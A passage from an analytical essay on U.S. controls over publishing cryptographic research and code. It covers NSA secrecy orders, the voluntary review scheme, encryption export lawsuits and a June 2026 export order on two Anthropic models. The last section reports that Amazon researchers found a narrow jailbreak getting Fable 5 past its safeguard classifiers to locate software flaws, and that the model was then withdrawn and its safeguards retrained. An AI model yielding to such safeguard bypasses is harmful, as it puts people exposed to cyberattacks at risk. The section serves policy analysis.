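The second order went to Carl Nicolai and his partners, mostly based in Seattle, who had invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. Time reported that the device cost about $100, far less than similar ones, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consultancies, both of which they declined.

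The same reader quotes a declassified NSA article on how the agency handled their application in April 1978. The device used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a wide band of frequencies to make it harder to intercept. The two directorates responsible for research and for protecting American communications opposed a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that so many unclassified systems already used the technique that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted an order. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director in the month of Meyer's letter, decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested one.

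The inventors then had trouble finding out which agency to challenge. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the patent office named the Army as the agency responsible. Olwell, who was helping the inventors, later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible for the order. When private efforts failed, the group took their story to Shapley, and *Science* published it on 8 September 1978.

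The government rescinded Davida's order in June, after about two months, and Nicolai's in October, after about six. James Constant, the radar inventor who relied on the formal appeals, had waited 15 months. Publicity seems to have helped Davida and Nicolai more than the formal procedure did, and they could complain about the orders in public without describing their inventions.

### The Justice Department's opinion

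While both orders were in force, the government's own lawyers rejected Meyer's legal theory. On 11 May 1978 John Harmon, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent an opinion to Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser. The office concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas was a prior restraint without meaningful safeguards, and so unconstitutional.

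The opinion was advice within the executive branch. No court had struck down the rules, and ITAR remained in force. A later Department of Justice memorandum describes the opinion's subject as information that private scientists and mathematicians had developed "independent of government supervision or support". But Martin Hellman at Stanford had an NSF grant, and the NSF and the Navy had jointly paid for the work on RSA, the public-key cipher from MIT. The opinion therefore did not clearly protect some of the papers that worried the NSA most, though a government grant is a weak reason for letting officials license what a professor may publish.

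### A draft law and a dispute over grants

Inman had asked a committee of senior NSA officials for options. One faction wanted to do nothing, because a public argument would draw attention to weak codes and lead foreign governments, especially in the Third World, to buy better equipment. The other options were a new law and voluntary cooperation from companies and universities.

Inman first sought legislation. The agency's chief lawyer, Daniel Silver, drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. Anyone who defied the board could have gone to prison for five years. The bill was milder than the born-secret rule for nuclear information because restrictions required a board decision and would expire. Even so, Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Carter's staff and much of Congress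 wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over civilian technology, and Carter had signed a directive putting the Commerce Department in charge of protecting unclassified information outside national defense. A House subcommittee held critical hearings at which Davida testified.

The agency also tried to influence research through the grants that paid for it. In 1975 an NSF grantee had asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography, and the NSF's lawyers found no basis for this. Two NSA officials visited the NSF in the spring of 1977 to ask for a larger role. The NSF agreed to send them proposals for comment, but it kept the power to decide and said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

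Reviewing proposals gave the NSA less warning than it might have hoped. Its reviewers read the application for the work that produced RSA, but the wording was so general that they returned it without comment. The resulting paper described the method that GCHQ was still keeping secret.

In the summer of 1980 Inman told the NSF that openly publishing the results of two new proposals, from the RSA inventors Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The NSF went ahead with its own grants but tightened the terms. Adleman's award, in December 1980, required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest because it considered the clause unnecessary, as it already sent its cryptography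 papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF agreed on different language, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

MIT would share its results with the NSA but would not commit to waiting for an answer. That distinction also shaped the voluntary scheme that other universities were negotiating at the time.

### Inman's appeal and the voluntary scheme

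Inman had begun talking to academics soon after he took office. At Berkeley he met a room of hostile faculty and, by his own account, had "a dialogue of the deaf" for an hour. The university's vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, then asked his colleagues how they would deal with the danger if Inman was telling the truth about it. They began to discuss compromises and asked for a mediator that both sides trusted. Inman took the request to the NSF's director, who suggested the American Council on Education, a university association.

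In January 1979 Inman gave what Johnson describes as the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that publishing cryptology without controls endangered the country, and admitted that his agency would no longer be in business if it never broke codes. He asked for a dialogue, but added that the government might have to impose restrictions in the most sensitive cases. After the failed bill and the Justice Department's opinion, he had little law to support such restrictions.

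The council created the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. The group rejected this partly because its members had not sought clearances and so could not judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected more cooperation if submission was voluntary.

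The group published its recommendations as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). The scheme worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the professional societies and announced which topics it wanted to see.
2. An author sent a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it promptly and could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as it could.
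4. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, with two members named by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

Neither authors nor journals had to take part, and they could ignore the NSA's requests even if they did.

Hellman, the most prominent critic of DES, voted for the scheme. Inman had spent some time persuading him in private, and Johnson writes that Hellman and others had come to accept that their work raised a real security question. Davida cast the only vote against it and wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that no one could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence for controls.

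By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers submitted by their authors, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It thought two had implications for national security, and both times the author and the agency reached an agreement. The agency asked for little for the other papers, so these figures show that cryptographers would let the NSA read their work, but not how many would have agreed to withhold an important result.

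The NSA had the same doubt. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published because the journal and the agency were reading it at the same time. They expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field. The RSA paper had been a breakthrough of this kind, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman would have had a great deal to lose by withholding it.

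Alongside the review, the NSA began funding unclassified research. It made its first award in fiscal 1982, and Hellman was among the first applicants. The compulsory system that Davida feared did not follow. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes Inman as later saying that he should have worried less about damage to the agency's eavesdropping and more about how quickly the researchers could make their ciphers available.

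The voluntary scheme seems to have faded without formally ending. It had suited a field of a few dozen American researchers who mostly knew one another, but the field was less like that each year. Xerox still sent a paper for review in 1989, and what followed made the scheme look much less voluntary.

### The order on Shamir, Fiat and Feige

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel found a practical way for someone to prove their identity without revealing any secret information. A shopper, for example, could prove that a card was genuine without revealing a number that a dishonest shopkeeper could copy. They applied for an American patent on 9 July. On 6 January 1987, three days before its six-month review period ended, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request.

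The inventors had already described the work at universities and conferences in the United States, Europe and Israel. According to *Moths to the Flame*, Shamir wrote to colleagues that the order required them to destroy their copies of the paper and warn everyone involved. The United States was trying to silence three Israelis about research they had done in Israel, and its order had no power over foreign scientists who had already heard the talks.

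The government withdrew the order within days of the news getting out. Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, attributes the reversal to "intervention from powerful sources". One of them was the NSA. Johnson writes that the agency helped get the order lifted and that Shamir thanked it. By then the NSA had spent years building relations with these researchers, and the Army's order could have undone much of that. Shamir thought the order was a bureaucratic mistake, perhaps caused by a mention of military uses in the application.

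### Ralph Merkle's paper

Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. In 1989 he wrote a paper on ciphers designed to run fast in ordinary software. Xerox sent it to the NSA under the voluntary scheme, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed.

John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had obtained a copy from one of the paper's reviewers. On 13 July he posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. He claimed in his message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), that the NSA had threatened to stop doing business with a division of Xerox. He added that no law prevented publication and that Xerox had made a "business decision". His account of the threat is secondhand, but even without a threat, Xerox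 had an obvious reason to keep a large customer happy.

Markoff (1989) reported in the *New York Times* that August, in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, that the posting went to more than 8,000 sites. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year. Xerox had complied with the NSA's request, as IBM had once complied with a similar one. The request still failed to stop the paper's release because Xerox had already let copies out for comment, and one reached a man who sold nothing to the NSA.

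### Why requests held longer than orders

The three secrecy orders failed for similar reasons. Each named a few people, but they belonged to a community that could protest publicly, and universities and scientific societies could pay for lawyers. The orders were also hard to defend on their merits. Shamir's invention was already public and Nicolai's relied on techniques that many others used, so an official defending either order would have had to explain what it still protected.

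Researchers had less to fight in a request than in a secrecy order. No one faced prison for refusing, so newspapers had no obvious victim to write about and researchers had no order to challenge in court. The NSA also offered benefits in return, including research money and the chance to avoid a new law, and most authors lost only a little time. Researchers cooperated on these terms for several years, but their cooperation depended on the NSA asking for very little.

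These well-known cases probably make secrecy orders look weaker than they were. An inventor who obeyed quietly would not have appeared in *Science*. In the mid-1980s the patent office was issuing about 150 orders a year, most of them to inventors who never became famous, and some of those inventors may have had no colleagues who understood what they had lost. The failures show that orders work badly against well-connected academics who have already talked about their research, but they are weaker evidence about a lone inventor or a company whose staff have all signed confidentiality agreements.

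### The Corson report and Directive 189

Cryptography was part of a wider argument in the early 1980s about American research reaching the Soviet Union. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, and Wallerstein wrote his account of the cryptographers for its 1982 report. The panel concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. The panel also recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

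Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the cryptographers' voluntary scheme. Cryptography was a very small field, few papers raised concerns, and the NSA understood the manuscripts it reviewed as well as anyone. In most sciences, the government would find it much harder to judge what effects a single paper might have.

President Ronald Reagan settled the policy for federally funded work in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, classification is the only appropriate way to impose it. An agency that funds a university project must therefore either classify the work or let the researchers publish it. The directive leaves existing statutes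 in place, so the rules for nuclear information still apply.

Its definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A company that keeps its methods to itself therefore gets no protection from the directive.

The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008, after complaints about restrictions imposed since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again in 2010. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal commentary from March 2026, calls it "still-current". The Commerce Department's export rules follow the same principle by exempting technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A university can lose this exemption if it accepts national security restrictions on its results, so agreeing to an agency's request for silence could now subject the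 research to export licensing.

Agencies have meanwhile found other ways to control unclassified research. The National Academies have warned that a newer label, "controlled unclassified information", blurs the line the directive drew. The defense authorization act for 2025 bars Defense Department money for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, according to the Association of American Universities. In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, announced automated vetting and more spot checks of the research it funds (Edwards, 2026, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*). A White House strategy that August called for similar vetting and continuous monitoring across federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. These rules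 mostly concern who does the research and with whom, and leave researchers free to publish what they find. But an agency can now refuse or withdraw money over a researcher's foreign partners without classifying anything.

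## Export controls on encryption software

Joseph Meyer's theory that publishing a paper on ciphers could be an illegal arms export persisted after the Justice Department issued an opinion against it in 1978. ITAR still listed encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s the State Department told a graduate student that he needed a licence to publish a mathematical paper and a program that filled fewer than four printed pages. By then, posting a program on the internet made it available worldwide, so a rule written for shipments abroad could also stop Americans from publishing to one another.

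### How publishing became exporting

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The move appeared to loosen controls, because the EAR normally stop applying to civilian technology once it is published. *§ 734.7 Published*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which now administers the EAR for the Commerce Department, counts unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as through open subscriptions, public libraries or conferences. *Publicly Available*, a summary from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, also lists public websites and the submission of manuscripts.

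The exemption can apply even before publication. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that a researcher who sends a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal needs no licence, because the planned publication would make the results public. For most technology, then, an owner willing to give up secrecy can end the export control by publishing.

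The Commerce Department denied this exemption to encryption software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the rules in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against its transfer abroad. The usual exceptions for fundamental research, teaching material and software already available from foreign sources did not apply. Yet anyone could export the same source code (the program text that a programmer writes) in a printed book.

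In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn tested whether the export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. The State Department let him export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several ciphers, but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington upheld the rules in 1996 without deciding whether source code is speech.

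The distinction between printed and electronic code had some logic, since typing in a long program from a book is slow and a single wrong character can break it. But a scanner eliminates most of the typing, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Even authors of books therefore could not be sure their code would be free from export controls.

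### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 as a free program that brought public-key cryptography to home computers. Someone else posted it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and a federal grand jury in California took up the case.

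Prosecutors would have had to argue that giving a program to Americans made Zimmermann responsible for copies that strangers sent overseas. Instead, they closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone and did not explain why.

MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version, which had been exported legally from the United States, and rebuilt the working program. The export rules delayed the program a little but did not keep it from foreigners who wanted it.

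The investigation still had an effect, because for three years any programmer could see what might happen to someone who posted encryption software. Zimmermann described his experience in a declaration for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, said in a declaration for the same case that he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules.

### Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit

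As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption. He described it in a paper, in two short programs, and in English instructions that restated the programs almost word for word.

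Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper on encryption, along with programs and instructions. Officials told him he would need a licence for all three. In June 1995, after he had sued, they said that the paper had never needed one, but they continued to restrict the programs and the instructions. A trial judge ruled for him under the State Department's rules in 1996 and under the Commerce Department's rules in 1997. The government appealed, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one.

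The judges first had to decide whether source code is speech. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, looked at how cryptographers use it. They write code to state a method precisely and let others test it, much as mathematicians write equations. Snuffle was a good example because Bernstein had submitted it without the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything.

The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. She also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes all constitutional protection. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

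She then turned to prior restraint. Officials judged each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A disappointed applicant could appeal only within the Commerce Department, and no court could review the final decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court had required three safeguards for licensing speech:

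- The restraint may last only for a short, specified period.
- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The majority held the encryption rules unconstitutional because they had no firm time limit and no judicial review. This holding was narrower than its reputation suggests, since a licensing system with firm deadlines and prompt access to a judge might have survived. Fletcher also stressed that much software is not expressive.

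Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein himself used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who export encryption software are supplying a tool. Few of its users can read the code or want to. He took the exemption for printed articles as a sign that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional when applied to his teaching and research, while leaving them in place for everyone else.

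Nelson was probably right about the typical export. But the rules required academics as well as software companies to get a licence, and officials could take as long as they liked to decide on an application. Nelson's approach would also have required each researcher to bring a separate lawsuit, which few could have afforded.

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the decision, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, which made the rehearing moot. Bernstein challenged the remaining restrictions, but the trial judge dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him. Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it binds no court, although judges still discuss its reasoning.

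### Peter Junger's website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified them, and officials replied that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. They said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

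The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people nearly always export encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The judge compared the code to encryption hardware.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel reversed the district judge. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The panel held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers communicate through it in a similar way. The code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

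For that stage the judges pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test courts use when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The government must show that the harm is real and "not merely conjectural", and that the restriction will directly reduce it. This test is much easier to satisfy than Justice Stewart's in the Pentagon Papers case. The judges added that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but found that the evidence before them did not settle whether it did here.

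The appeals court also did not decide whether the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The Commerce Department had changed the rules after the oral argument, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version. The decision set a precedent that source code is speech, but the court did not rule that Junger could post his programs without a licence.

### The relaxation of 2000

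The White House announced a looser policy in September 1999, and the Commerce Department put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could now post encryption source code online if they did not charge a fee or royalty for products made with it. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. The rule also let exporters ship mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits to any destination once the government had reviewed and classified them.

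The availability of encryption abroad had already weakened the case for the old rules. People in other countries were using PGP, foreign programmers could write their own ciphers, and the mathematics was in print. A licence requirement could stop an American from supplying foreign users, but those users could still get the same protection elsewhere.

That also made the rules expensive for American companies. For much of the decade they could easily export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, which take some 65,000 times less work to search than the 56-bit keys of DES. Their foreign competitors had no such limit. According to *Encryption's Bounty*, an opinion essay in The Ethical Spectacle, American companies legally avoided the rules by developing encryption products overseas and importing them. If many did so, the controls were moving cryptographic work out of the country.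 The National Academies' 1996 study of cryptography reported that vendors nonetheless avoided criticizing the rules publicly because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

The effect of the lawsuits is harder to measure. The new policy came four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision, while the government was asking for a rehearing. EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, a privacy group's copy of the January rule, attributes the change on source code partly to "open source" software development. That change also removed most of the restrictions that Bernstein and Junger were fighting, while companies still had to submit many commercial products for review. Companies had less reason to ask for an exemption limited to freely available code, so the lawsuits probably influenced that part of the rule, even if commerce drove the rest.

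In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, simplified exports again with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). According to BIS, publicly available encryption source code is now outside the EAR, and developers have to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". Commercial encryption products are still on the control list. Because the rules were relaxed, the government never had to defend the old ones before the Ninth Circuit's larger panel. It had similarly avoided an appellate ruling on nuclear secrecy by dropping its case against *The Progressive*.

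### Software that nobody reads

Bernstein and Junger had strong cases because they wanted to teach and had written code that specialists could read. Neither court settled whether a program is protected when almost all of its value lies in running it. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is speech, so Mark and Scher's comparison of model weights to object code does not show that weights lack protection.

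In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York considered a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The judges treated both source and object code as speech when one programmer shows it to another. They still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because Congress had aimed the ban at the program's ability to unlock discs.

The most recent appellate decision, issued on 12 February 2026, involved Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing plastic pistols without serial numbers. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. The company argued that all computer code is speech.

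The judges in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) disagreed. They held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should look at several facts:

- whether the code is readable source code or object code;
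- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The judges in Junger's case rejected the comparison between encryption software and music because a musical score cannot carry out a practical task simply by existing. They also thought that software does not become protected speech merely because it can teach, just as robbing a bank is not protected speech even if it shows someone very well how to do it.

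The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed file types without explaining what each one did or communicated, and the company had declined a chance to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That is true in the Third Circuit, which had never ruled on the question, but its test is harder to meet than the Sixth Circuit's rule that source code is speech.

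In August, Defense Distributed asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of 2 December the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

None of these courts ruled on model weights. People can learn little from reading the raw numbers, but researchers use software to study weights and learn how a model works, so specialists can learn something from published weights. Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer who released weights for that purpose could plausibly claim to be communicating, though the same file would also let anyone run the model. Even if the developer won that point, a court could follow *Corley* and uphold a restriction aimed at the model's capabilities.

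A company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model has a weaker claim. Because it has published nothing, the EAR's exemption for published software does not apply. It would also struggle to show that an export licence requirement stops it from communicating an idea to anyone.

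## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department created the first American export control on AI models, which covered only their weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of advanced chips to particular countries. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the control excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can contain them after publication.

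In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the department relied on powers other than the control on weights when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. It went further than that control by restricting people who used the models over the internet without receiving a copy.

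### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in a defensive program called Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A way around those safeguards, called a "jailbreak", could in principle give any Fable user some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

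Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the coming release several times and the government had not objected. A similar source in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. The company was already on bad terms with the administration, which had put it on a national security blacklist earlier that year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

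The warning came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

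On Friday the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of senior White House officials. They spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Anthropic refused, according to The Decoder, citing Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick giving it about 90 minutes to comply. It had switched off both models by 10 p.m.

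Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last "until further notice", according to the text, which Bloomberg obtained and The Straits Times printed in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

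The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but the deemed-export rule also covers foreigners inside the country, defined as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the order only by cutting off everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company, though the technical difficulty seems real for a product people use through a web page.

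### The dispute over the jailbreak

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions can be right, because Lutnick named the kind of danger the regulation requires but apparently offered no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

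The government's fullest public account came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who is quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company put its consumer product ahead of safety.

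Another reported motive was fear that Chinese users had gained unauthorized access. Nolan (2026) lists it alongside Jassy's warning in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

Anthropic gave its side on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak "narrow" because the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the few flaws this found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards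 without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

On 30 June, Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. The company said every other model it tried, including several of its own older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

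If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use the other models, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the Amazon report stayed private. Officials could also reply that even a bypass that exposes something harmless shows that the safeguards can fail. People who thought the underlying model was exceptionally dangerous might reasonably worry about what the next bypass would expose. Whether the order was proportionate depends largely on whether one judges a jailbreak by what it produced or by what it implies about the safeguards.

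Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On Sunday, 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. It had more than 80 signatures by Monday and 126 when SC Media reported on it. The signatories included executives at Sophos, Adobe and Zoom and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that the jailbreak enabled only ordinary review of code for weaknesses, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They argued that removing Fable would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

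Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's program for rewarding people who report bugs, had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her privately, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* and The Decoder. Most of the other signatories had presumably relied on Anthropic's description of it, so their number is better evidence about the industry's view of the policy than about the jailbreak. Some critics of the order also disliked the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the export controls, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down. Zack Korman, the co-founder of a security startup, noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it to so few organizations.

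### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials by video almost every day after the order, and in person at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria the company would have to meet to get the order lifted.

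Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days, Mythos 5 was available to these users while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since a short list of American companies and agencies is much easier to check than the public.

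On the same day, OpenAI also began a restricted release of its new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had not received an export order, but it had seen a competitor receive one two weeks earlier.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of his letter, he cited three commitments from Anthropic:

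- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on standards for present and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

That day Anthropic made more detailed promises to give officials earlier access to advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why another part of the same department had considered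 the model too dangerous to leave online.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The outage lasted 19 days from the order on 12 June to the model's return, or 18 days if counted to the lifting of the controls.

### The legal basis

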